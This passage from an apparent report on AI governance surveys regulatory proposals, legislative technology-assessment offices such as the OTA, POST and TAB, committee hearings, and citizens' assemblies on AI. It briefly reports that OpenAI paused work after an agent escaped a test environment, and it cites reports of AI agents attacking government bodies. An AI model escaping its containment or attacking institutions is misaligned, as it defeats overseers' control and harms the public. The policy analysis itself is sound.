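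*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. If companies have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to be careful, and no official has to guess in advance which models are dangerous. Liability is a serious alternative for harms that a court can trace to a company and that the company can afford to pay for.

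The charge of regulatory capture is partly right. A company that helps write the rules can make its own practices the legal standard, and a compulsory wait could make it harder for rivals to overtake the leader. Some supporters of regulation share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say no regulation is needed but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

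However, Amodei's plan would exempt small companies, which weakens the usual complaint that regulation shuts out newcomers. The plan would also give officials the power to block Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an odd way for the company to capture its regulators unless it expected to control how they used that power.

Others doubt that Anthropic means it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the company's earlier call for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. The later delay is some evidence against that view, though investors don't seem to have minded it. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Even if Amodei's motives were entirely selfish, Congress would still need to know whether the wait would make AI safer.

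### Agreed limits, a ban, or ordinary regulation

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. They argue that even if AI shares human aims, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve.

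They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A common measure would help companies compare models, but perplexity may not show how good a model is at hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI has shown that it can stop, at least briefly. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment.

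Others want development stopped. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a superhuman AI safe aims, and that the first serious failure would leave no chance to correct it. If they are right, none of the conditions for a calculated risk can be met. In October 2025, a looser coalition signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it.

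Critics usually object that a ban would be unenforceable, since any country that broke it could gain a great advantage. Supporters answer that frontier training needs huge data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors could monitor. This argument becomes less convincing if better methods allow companies to train dangerous models with less hardware.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish what AI can do from how quickly organisations put it to use. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads in the same way, regulators of medicine, banking and transport will have time to adapt their existing rules. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may build AI, because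 they think such restrictions would concentrate power and create new points of failure.

AI has so far had little effect on employment and GDP, which fits the argument that slow adoption limits its risks. But slow adoption gives little protection against attackers who use AI or agents that escape their developers, because neither has to wait for businesses to reorganize around the technology. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, cites reports of AI agents from American companies attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

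British ministers haven't settled on one of these positions. Burnham calls for guardrails, and the Prime Minister's Office says the Budget added £500 million for testing, cyber defences and protecting public services. Narayan, the AI minister, told a party conference audience that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the infrastructure and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. A lawyer quoted by Breese called this an overstatement, because copyright owners can sue a developer but the law doesn't forbid training itself.

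### Disagreements about facts and about values

| Position | Belief about facts | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption first | Strong rules would cost America more progress than they would save in harm | Losing the lead to China is among the worst outcomes |
| Waits and compulsory tests | Companies can make AI safe if they have more time | The benefits justify some remaining risk |
| Agreed limits | Companies can show that safeguards work at each level | Human control matters more than building superintelligence |
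| A ban | Nobody can control superhuman AI, and states could enforce a ban | No benefit justifies risking everyone's life without consent |
| Ordinary regulation | AI will spread slowly enough for existing regulators | Concentrated power is a danger to take as seriously as misuse |

Evidence could narrow many of the factual disputes. Evaluators can record what they find during a waiting period, economists can measure how fast firms adopt AI, and inspectors can test whether they can detect a hidden training run. The claim that superhuman AI is uncontrollable is harder to check, because the most direct test would be to build it.

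The argument about China mixes facts and values. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. The factual questions are whether a 90-day wait would use up much of that lead and whether China would agree to a similar wait. How much extra danger to accept to keep an authoritarian state from leading is a question of values, and two ministers who read the same intelligence report could still disagree about it.

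Consent is also mainly a question of values. Someone with an incurable disease may want to accept a risk that a healthy neighbour would refuse, but frontier AI exposes both to it. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence, yet they propose that AI companies agree on the limits.

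## How parliaments get expertise of their own

If society is to decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence, elected legislatures will have to make many of the decisions. Their members must judge what ministers tell them about policy and what companies tell them about models. Unless parliament has technical knowledge of its own, they can question both at length and still not know which answers to believe.

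Suppose a minister tells a committee that voluntary testing of frontier models works well. The committee asks the AI companies, which prefer voluntary testing, and they agree with the minister. Both the minister and the companies benefit from the claim, and neither has a reason to mention tests that never took place. To ask about those, members need their own adviser who knows which tests to expect. In November 2026, even the Liaison Committee heard AISI's warning from Burnham, who chose which passages to read out.

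Members of Congress had the same complaint in the 1960s. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes Senator Edward Bartlett, who said in 1963 that committees too often took advice from the scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher described Congress as "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in government agencies. The number of committee staff then fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015, according to a review that Congress ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration.

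### Six ways to get expertise

| Instrument | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Putting witnesses on the record in public | Minutes per witness |
| Committee inquiry | Testing evidence and agreeing recommendations across parties | Members have many other subjects |
| Special commission | A large subject that cuts across committees | Its knowledge scatters when it closes |
| Research service | Quick, neutral answers for any member | Mostly summarises published work |
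| Technology assessment office | Comparing policy options in depth | Slow, and easy to cut |
| Fellows | Technical help inside a member's office | Short stays, sometimes on a donor's money |

Research services are usually a parliament's quickest source of expertise. On 12 October 2026, the day before MPs questioned four AI companies, the House of Commons Library published *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), an introduction to the subject. Members can learn from a briefing like this what experts disagree about, but its author can't test a model or spend a year comparing laws.

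Special commissions study a subject in more depth and can include outside experts alongside members of parliament. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, ran one on AI from 2018 to 2020 with 19 members of parliament and 19 experts. The commission published a report of about 800 pages and then disbanded, so nobody had the job of updating the report when ChatGPT came out two years later.

Fellows are specialists who typically spend a year or two in a legislator's office. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973. A fellow can read a draft bill overnight and point out a definition that won't work. Members should ask who pays a fellow, though, because a fellow may give excellent advice and still share the funder's view of which risks matter most. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic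 risks from AI, was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress.

### The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, done for a legislature or government. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to do this work. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed the office, and its chair alternated between the chambers. The board appointed the director for a term of up to six years. A council that included ten outside experts advised the board.

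An OTA study usually began with a request from a committee chair, who could also ask on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not. Staff then defined the question and hired outside contractors, since no office could employ a specialist on every technology. They also set up an advisory panel of experts and interested groups who disagreed with one another. After outside reviewers commented on the draft, the OTA published a report that set out policy options without recommending any, a role close to that of Pielke's honest broker. A study could take 18 months or more.

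The OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. For the agency's last decade, Congress limited it to 143 staff, not counting contractors. The OTA produced about 750 publications, from full assessments to workshop proceedings.

Both parties took years to trust the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) recounts that by 1977 the first director had resigned, the board's Republican vice-chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The board then stopped taking part in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, and John Gibbons, the director from 1979, kept the office out of party disputes.

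In 1984 the Pentagon asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to withdraw a paper that doubted President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The OTA refused. Its director, John Gibbons, had three outside analysts review the paper, and they advised him to stand by it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that all three had been unsympathetic to missile defence. Asking the plan's supporters to choose one of the reviewers would have made that complaint harder to sustain.

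Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections and promised to shrink government, starting with Congress. Ron Packard, who managed the budget bill in the House, said the OTA had "done a good job" but other agencies could do the same work. A rescue plan would have moved a smaller OTA into the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year instead of $22 million. The plan failed, and the OTA closed in 1995.

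People who knew the office disagree about why it closed. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) cites a magazine article's claim that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, "particularly despised" it for casting doubt on conservative ideas. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, thought it was simply a small office that got lost in the rush to make cuts. The Federation of American Scientists blames the closure on too few members of Congress using it.

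These explanations fit together. Democrats had controlled the House since the OTA was founded, so every House committee chair who asked for a study was a Democrat. Most Republicans had never been able to order a study and had little to lose when the office closed.

### What replaced it, and attempts to bring it back

Congress gradually gave the work to its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO began in 2002 with a trial study of biometrics at the border and had published 16 assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a science and technology team, with plans to expand from 49 people to as many as 140. By September 2025 it counted close to 40 assessments since 2019. It also publishes two-page explainers, including one on AI agents.

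The GAO suits this work in some ways, since it has a reputation for neutrality and experience getting information from agencies. But auditors check whether a programme did what the law required, while technology assessors have to consider laws that don't exist yet. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who sat on the OTA's board, warned in 1995 that 4% of the GAO's staff had doctorates, compared with 58% at the OTA. The GAO has since hired many more scientists, but it still has no bipartisan board of members of Congress to protect a controversial study.

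The GAO's funding is also uncertain. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* would give it $611.9 million, about a quarter less than in 2026. An amendment to increase the sum failed by 33 to 27 in May 2026, according to the committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026). Such a cut could reduce the science team's staff even if nobody in Congress objected to its work.

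Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so in principle it could revive the office just by funding it and appointing a board. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left the money out. Later bills attracted fewer and fewer sponsors, almost all of them Democrats.

The newest bill to reopen the office has a Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* that the bill, introduced in late October 2026, would also rename the office and require it to answer questions within two weeks. Sean Casten, one of the few members with expertise in any technical field, says he is confident in judging energy technologies but can't claim the same expertise in cyber security, according to a joint statement on the bill, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte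 Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (U.S. Representative Don Beyer, 2026).

The two-week limit would fix the old OTA's best-known fault, its slowness, but two weeks is too short to compare licensing with liability properly, so the office would also need to do longer studies. Its staff could include scientists on leave from industry for up to a year, so it would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. The bill specifies no funding, and its sponsors introduced it with about two months left in this Congress.

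A rival plan would build on the GAO. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a temporary body that Congress set up, drafted the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), which would write the GAO's science team into law for ten years and give it $13.4 million a year. The commission's second draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create a science and technology adviser for Congress. The National Academy of Public Administration had recommended such an adviser in 2019, along with a stronger science team at the GAO. A bill that writes an existing team into law is probably easier to pass than one that creates a new agency, though $13.4 million a year is small beside the $200 million that the House bill would take from the GAO.

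### POST, TAB and STOA

European parliaments set up smaller offices while the OTA was still running. The sizes and times below are approximate.

| | POST (United Kingdom) | TAB (Germany) | STOA (European Parliament) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1989 | 1990 | 1987 |
| Size | Under 20 staff, plus doctoral students on placements | About a dozen researchers at an outside institute | About ten officials, plus outside contractors |
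| Who sets the agenda | A board of MPs, peers and outside experts | The research committee, from requests by all committees | A panel of members of the European Parliament |
| Usual product | A short briefing | A book-length report | A study by outside researchers |
| Usual time | A few months | About two years | About a year |

POST's short briefings suit members who have ten minutes before a debate, while TAB's reports suit committees preparing a law. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs TAB under contract, which gives the researchers some independence from the parties, and the parties normally choose its subjects by consensus. That makes it hard to call a study partisan, but it may also exclude the most divisive subjects. STOA can hire specialists for each study, but it then relies on its few officials to judge their work well.

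TAB can work much faster when members need it to. In early 2023 the Bundestag's research committee asked for a study of ChatGPT, which had been public for only a few months. Steffen Albrecht of TAB finished it in April, and the committee discussed it with experts in a public session that month. The study explained how language models work and how they might affect education, research and public services.

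The study's effect on the law is hard to see. The binding rules for such models came from the EU's AI Act, which the Bundestag didn't write. Governments and the European Parliament were negotiating the Act at the time, and the study could help Bundestag members question German ministers about those negotiations.

### The House task force of 2024

In February 2024 the leaders of both parties in the US House of Representatives set up a task force on AI with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats. The Republican Jay Obernolte chaired it, and the Democrat Ted Lieu was co-chair. In December it published a report of more than 250 pages with 89 recommendations. The task force favored acting step by step, mostly through the agencies that already regulate each industry, and avoided proposing one general law. It couldn't put a bill to a vote, and it ended with that Congress a few weeks later.

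Congress has since acted mainly on sexual deepfakes. A May 2025 law made it a crime to publish them without the consent of the person shown. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue, but Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that it had not advanced further by August. A bill against deceptive deepfakes of election candidates had been introduced but had not advanced.

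The House and Senate disagreed on wider AI rules. The task force had recommended studying existing AI regulation across industries, but in May 2025 the House voted to block most state AI laws for ten years as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1.

Both leaders of the task force have continued to write bills. Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act would set up a broad federal framework. A list of bills from the American Action Forum, a think tank, shows that it went to seven House committees, any of which can slow it down. Obernolte and Trahan (2026) published a draft in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that opens with rules for frontier AI. Neither proposal has become law. Congress doesn't have to respond to its own task force, so finding out what happened to the 89 recommendations requires searching through the bills one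 at a time.

### A good hearing, step by step

The British House of Commons has come closer to a full cycle of questions, evidence, report and reply. Its business committee questioned AI companies on 13 October 2026 and reported five weeks later.

The first step is to agree on the questions. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee three weeks before the hearing, listed questions that members might ask, including whether the law should require safety tests before release. Early notice gives the companies' critics time to send in evidence on the same points and leaves witnesses no excuse for saying they don't have the figures, though it also gives companies time to prepare evasive answers.

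Next, the committee should put the same question to experts who disagree. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels of about an hour each: four AI researchers and critics, then one representative each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and finally the head of AISI with two senior civil servants. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) says members put evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees straight to the companies.

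That order worked against the companies' usual advantage, which is that nobody else in the room knows how they operate. But the four companies shared an hour, so each had about 15 minutes, including questions. At least three sent policy staff, who may not know how a particular test was run. A committee could instead seat one critic beside one company engineer and ask both how often the company's safeguards fail and how they know. It could also have its own technical adviser suggest follow-up questions.

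Committees send written questions after a hearing because witnesses can't recall every figure and often promise to "write to the committee". The committee should ask for specific facts, set a deadline and say that it will publish the reply. Chi Onwurah did all three in a House of Commons letter to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in September 2026, although no hearing had preceded it. She gave Narayan two weeks to reply. One of her questions was about Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA, a public agency that funds research, and had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked what assessment of this conflict of interest the government had made before letting him keep the chair.

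It is easier to give a vague reply when the question is vague. That same month Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote to Narayan about the government's general approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) answered within a week that ministers were "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which Byrne could not have disproved.

Finally, the committee reports and the government replies by a deadline. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, named ten gaps in British law. These included the lack of any legal power to get access to models, require incident reports or halt a model's release. British governments normally have two months to respond to a select committee, in this case until 18 January 2027. The committee also plans to keep its inquiry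 open, track its recommendations and return to unanswered questions.

A slower inquiry can hear from more of the people AI affects. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), covered deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and the use of AI to flag workers for discipline. It found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that developers can too easily pass liability to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. The committee stopped taking written evidence in September 2025, according to its inquiry page, a year before it reported. That delay matters less for findings on prisoners' rights than it would for a list of the newest models' capabilities.

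Ireland's parliament set up a joint committee solely on AI in 2025. That November, the British-Irish Parliamentary Assembly opened its *Artificial intelligence* inquiry into whether small firms are falling behind large ones in using AI.

### Are such offices slow, redundant or ignored?

The criticism that these offices are too slow is fair for findings about what AI can do, which could be out of date before an 18-month study is published. But a comparison of licensing with liability stays current longer, because courts and companies change more slowly than AI models. Offices can therefore publish that kind of analysis once and update the technical findings every few months. TAB's ChatGPT study shows that a small office can produce a useful paper in weeks if members of parliament accept less depth.

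The official reason for closing the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was that it duplicated work done elsewhere, and a parliamentary office today would risk duplicating even more. The *International AI Safety Report* already summarises the science, so the office would be more useful if it worked out what that science means for a bill parliament will vote on.

Some overlap with the government's experts is also necessary. AISI belongs to the government, so a parliament that relied on it alone would be using ministers' own evidence to check them. Outside institutions often don't produce what legislators want. Jon Peha, an engineer who has advised Congress, pointed out in 2006 that the US National Academies usually seek a consensus on what Congress should do, while many members want the advantages and drawbacks of each option so they can choose.

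It is harder to measure whether lawmakers use the advice. In 1979 a senator repeated the accusation that most OTA studies "end up in the warehouse gathering dust". A study may also persuade members to drop a bad clause before they publish a bill, without anyone outside knowing. Britain's deadline at least requires ministers to say which recommendations they reject, although they can miss it or reply without committing to anything.

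Members are more likely to use an office they can approach themselves. Duffany describes a proposal by Zach Graves and Daniel Schuman, two specialists on Congress, to make a new American office more accessible to ordinary members and to give its director more power. Opening the office to every member would bring in many minor questions, and staff would need the right to refuse some. But it would also give members of both parties a reason to defend the office's budget, a protection the OTA lacked in 1995.

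## Asking the public: citizens' assemblies and consultations

A parliament with good technical advice still has to judge what its voters would accept, and experts have no special knowledge of that. Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI system to decide which emergency patients doctors see first. Staff now overlook 100 urgent cases a year, including 10 among patients who speak little English. With the system they would overlook 60, including 20 in that group. Engineers can measure these figures and estimate the cost of improving them, but they can't say whether 50 fewer mistakes for most patients justify 10 more for a minority.

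Frontier AI raises questions for whole countries about which risks are acceptable, who should bear them, and what benefits would make them worthwhile. Experts can supply the facts and say how sure they are. Members of the public can say which trade-offs they would accept, and elected politicians then decide and answer for the decision. But most people have never had a reason to think about these trade-offs, so their answers depend heavily on how a government asks.

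### Polls and open consultations

A poll records people's views without giving them time to learn about the issue or discuss it. Frazier argues in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polls give only broad indications of what people think about AI rules. For example, in a Swiss survey of 734 people, described in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 70% wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly. But when asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% named the Swiss government and 27% didn't know. A minister could tell from this that strict rules would be popular, but not which rules people want or what they would give up for them.

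In an open consultation, a government publishes questions and anyone can reply. This helps it discover practical problems. A small hospital might point out, for example, that nobody on its weekend shift could file an incident report within 24 hours. But the replies are a poor measure of public opinion, because people decide for themselves whether to reply and some replies may be fake. In 2017 the US communications regulator received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student.

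The consultation before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026 is more informative because the organisers compared groups. Governments put building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, a split that a single total would have hidden. Civil society sent the most submissions, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). Even if all 193 UN member states had sent one, governments would have accounted for less than 13% of the 1,500 or more submissions.

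The ranking is rough because the questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its reply, asked respondents to select up to four themes for urgent action. A theme that everyone considered only the fourth most urgent could therefore have come first. The two priorities also overlap, since a country without trained testers can't check whether a model is safe. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, describes a consensus that the process should continue, but only about a third of the submissions, or about 500, asked for this. Aneja and Gupta add that it is unclear how the organisers will use people's suggestions.

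### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, as juries are. Members hear evidence, discuss it over several days and vote on recommendations. A stakeholder assembly instead draws its members from organisations with an interest in the subject. The University of Edinburgh held one in spring 2026 with 99 participants, and the resulting report called for a citizens' assembly on AI, according to the university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

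The lottery usually has two stages. Belgium's government invited 16,200 people to enrol for its 2024 panel on AI, according to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024). Half of the invitations went to people in poorer circumstances, who are less likely to volunteer. The organisers then drew 60 members from the 1,170 people who enrolled, balancing the group by region, language, age, sex and social background. They reserved a third of the places for people aged 16 to 25. Each member received €320, and the organisers provided childcare and, for those who lived far away, hotel rooms. All 60 turned up, and only three dropped out. Even so, only 10 members had left education before upper secondary school, short of the target of 13.

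Quotas correct only for characteristics that organisers measure, so they can miss enthusiasm for AI. If 30% of a country is keen on AI, and keen people are three times as likely as others to volunteer, they would make up 56% of the volunteers. Balancing the panel by age and region might hardly change that. Organisers can also ask volunteers what they think of AI and balance the panel by their answers, as Climate Assembly UK did in 2020 with people's level of concern about climate change.

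Next, experts who disagree with one another brief the members. If the subject is compulsory testing of models, an AI company and one of its critics could each nominate two speakers and comment on the reading material before members see it. Members then talk in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure everyone gets a turn. They call speakers back to answer further questions, draft recommendations and vote. A secret ballot makes it easier to disagree with the group.

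An assembly's vote is only a rough measure of national opinion. If 60 members vote 35 to 25 for a rule, that is 58% support, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The members' reasons are usually more useful to a minister than the count, and a report should include the minority's reasons too.

Finally, the government replies. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* treats acting on the results as a separate stage from preparing and running the assembly. In a good reply, the government says whether it accepts each recommendation and explains why.

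### Belgium's panel of 60

The Belgian panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024. The organisers asked members how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what governments and companies should focus on for the next five years. Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, says in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* that members produced a vision of what is desirable rather than a list of recommendations. Their nine messages included a call for AI to help workers without replacing them and a warning that a few companies hold too much power.

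Members answered the same questions on a scale from 1 to 5 before and after the panel. On average, their trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, their worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and their belief that it threatens jobs fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

Those changes are large, but it is hard to know what caused them. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the sessions and report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers changed the choice of speakers for the last weekend because they thought members had been too critical of AI. The panel heard more than 40 experts, mostly from universities, consultancies and business, and none from trade unions or digital rights groups. Members may have worried less because they had learned more about AI, or because they had heard too few of its critics.

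Petit and Oleart call the panel "citizenwashing", a show of public involvement that lends support to policies already chosen. They also say it served the interests of large technology companies. The timing supports the first charge, because EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The second charge is less convincing, because members raised the idea of a tax on robots and wanted polluters to pay for AI's environmental damage, which large technology companies are unlikely to want.

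The panel had no clear effect on policy. A statement published by Press Club Brussels acknowledged that the AI Act did not fully address the members' concerns, especially about the environment and deepfakes. This finding could have helped negotiators if it had come a year earlier.

### Taiwan's deliberative poll

In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the American political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive balanced information, talk in small groups, question experts and then answer the questionnaire again. Participants don't have to agree on recommendations, so the method can handle hundreds of people and record how each person's answers change.

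Taiwan held a citizens' assembly online on the afternoon of 23 March 2024. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has described it as a response to scammers' deepfake advertisements. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the government texted 200,000 random numbers, received 1,760 valid replies and brought together 447 people in 44 groups. *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the first topic as a choice between stronger self-regulation by large platforms and stronger government supervision. The other topics concerned how platforms should use AI against false information.

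Participedia, a database of public participation projects, records that 436 people completed both surveys. Their answers changed in different directions:

| Share who agreed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a positive effect on daily life | 67.2% | 76.5% |
| AI has a negative effect on daily life | 16.1% | 34.9% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |
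| Government should suspend AI systems that break information standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% |

Participants became more aware of both the benefits and the harms of AI, which is a better sign of balanced information than greater awareness of only one. The large fall in support for disclosing algorithms suggests that an ordinary poll would have misled ministers. People may have realised, for instance, that scammers can use a published algorithm to avoid detection.

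The survey was less clear on whether participants wanted platforms or the government to bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information. Afterwards, 85.3% agreed that platforms should and 86.2% agreed that the government should, so at least 71% must have agreed with both. Participants rated each statement separately and never had to choose between them. They were also unusually well educated, with 88% having been to college.

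The effect on policy is uncertain. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says the results correspond to a draft anti-fraud law requiring advertising platforms to disclose deepfakes, which parliament passed that July. But most of the proposals in the survey had more than 80% support, so almost any law on the subject would have matched some of them. To show that the participants influenced the law, the ministry would have to identify a clause it added or changed because of them.

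### Assemblies in Switzerland and Snohomish County

The Swiss researchers followed their survey with a citizens' assembly in November 2025. They had written to 7,000 people and selected 40 of the 177 who were willing to give up four days. Nearly half of the volunteers had a university-level education, but the researchers reduced the share to 38% in the final group. Members made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, independent audits and a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

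Preventing unemployment received only 9% of the choices in the survey question about priorities, but the assembly made work one of its five main issues. Discussion may have raised a concern that people hadn't considered when filling in a form, although a group of 40 could also differ from the survey sample by chance. No government had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised to respond to it.

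In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked a narrower question about how the county itself should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that 40 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. A county can change how its own staff use AI without waiting for a national law, so residents should be able to check fairly soon which proposals it has adopted.

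### Objections and replies

Citizens' assemblies can be expensive. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, which brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020, cost more than €5 million. Members' fees are usually a small part of the bill. In Belgium they came to about €18,000, and the organisers also paid for facilitators, travel and hotels. For a testing rule that costs £2 billion a year, spending £5 million to improve the decision would add only 0.25% to the first year's cost. For a minor rule, an online deliberative poll or a few discussion groups would make more sense.

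Organisers can also influence the result through their choice of question, speakers and reading material, and members won't necessarily notice. The Swiss participants rated their organisers' neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, but people new to a subject can't easily tell which arguments they haven't heard. The EPFL AI Center had also supplied one of the main speakers. An independent committee with members from opposing sides should therefore approve the question and the speakers, and the organisers should publish any later changes. A government could also run two panels with different organisers and see whether they reach similar conclusions.

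Governments may accept the recommendations they like and ignore the rest. President Macron promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected three and weakened others. A government is entitled to reject advice, but it should promise beforehand to answer every recommendation by a fixed date. Governments can also avoid awkward subjects by never holding an assembly on them. In Belgium's German-speaking community, a permanent citizens' council drawn by lot can choose the subjects itself.

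Some critics see assemblies as rivals to elected representatives. Voters can't remove assembly members, who are chosen by lottery, the way they can remove a member of parliament. Petit and Oleart cite the philosopher Cristina Lafont, who wrote that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". She argues that everyone outside the assembly would have to defer to people they didn't choose and whose discussions they didn't hear.

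This is a good argument against giving assemblies the power to make law, but a weaker one against asking them for advice. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. A parliamentary committee then examined the proposal, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Elected members can also take part in the discussion. Belgium's foreign ministry describes debates between members of parliament and citizens drawn by lot. The Brussels regional parliament has held such debates since 2021 in committees of 15 members and 45 residents, the first of which dealt with 5G mobile networks.

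### A global assembly on the pace of AI

The most ambitious proposal is an assembly to help decide how fast frontier AI should advance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, compares the race between AI companies and between countries to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. All would prefer to share the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

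Suppose that slowing down together is worth 3 points to each country, racing ahead is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should slow down if it thinks the others are more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang therefore want to build trust through inspections and a witness that all sides find credible. They argue that a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, could help build this trust.

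The argument depends on whether governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If a government values being ahead more than shared safety, reassurance won't make it slow down. An assembly also can't inspect a data centre or punish a country that cheats, and members from authoritarian states might not feel free to speak. It could still help answer a question of values: how long people would wait for AI's benefits in return for a lower risk.

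Campaigners want to bring such discussions into the UN. Citizens' Track on AI proposes combining local community assemblies with global deliberation. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked the UN to use people's wish to join the debate. Governments could test the idea at the Dialogue's next session, in May 2027, by agreeing to answer a few recommendations from the public.

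### When to hold an assembly

An assembly is worth its cost when people disagree mainly about values, the government hasn't yet made up its mind, and experts can describe the options clearly. The Belgian organisers left out explanations of how AI works because they considered citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". That is a sensible division of labour, but members still need enough technical knowledge to understand the options. One Belgian member abstained from a vote because he felt poorly equipped to join the debate.

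A government could usefully ask an assembly whether to delay a medical AI model by six months for extra safety tests, or who should compensate victims when nobody can show which company's model caused the harm. It should leave the question of whether a model can help someone build a weapon to testers. An assembly can't respond to an attack already under way, because recruiting and briefing its members takes months, but ministers can ask one beforehand which emergency powers people would accept, and for how long.

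## Writing rules that can be changed as the technology changes

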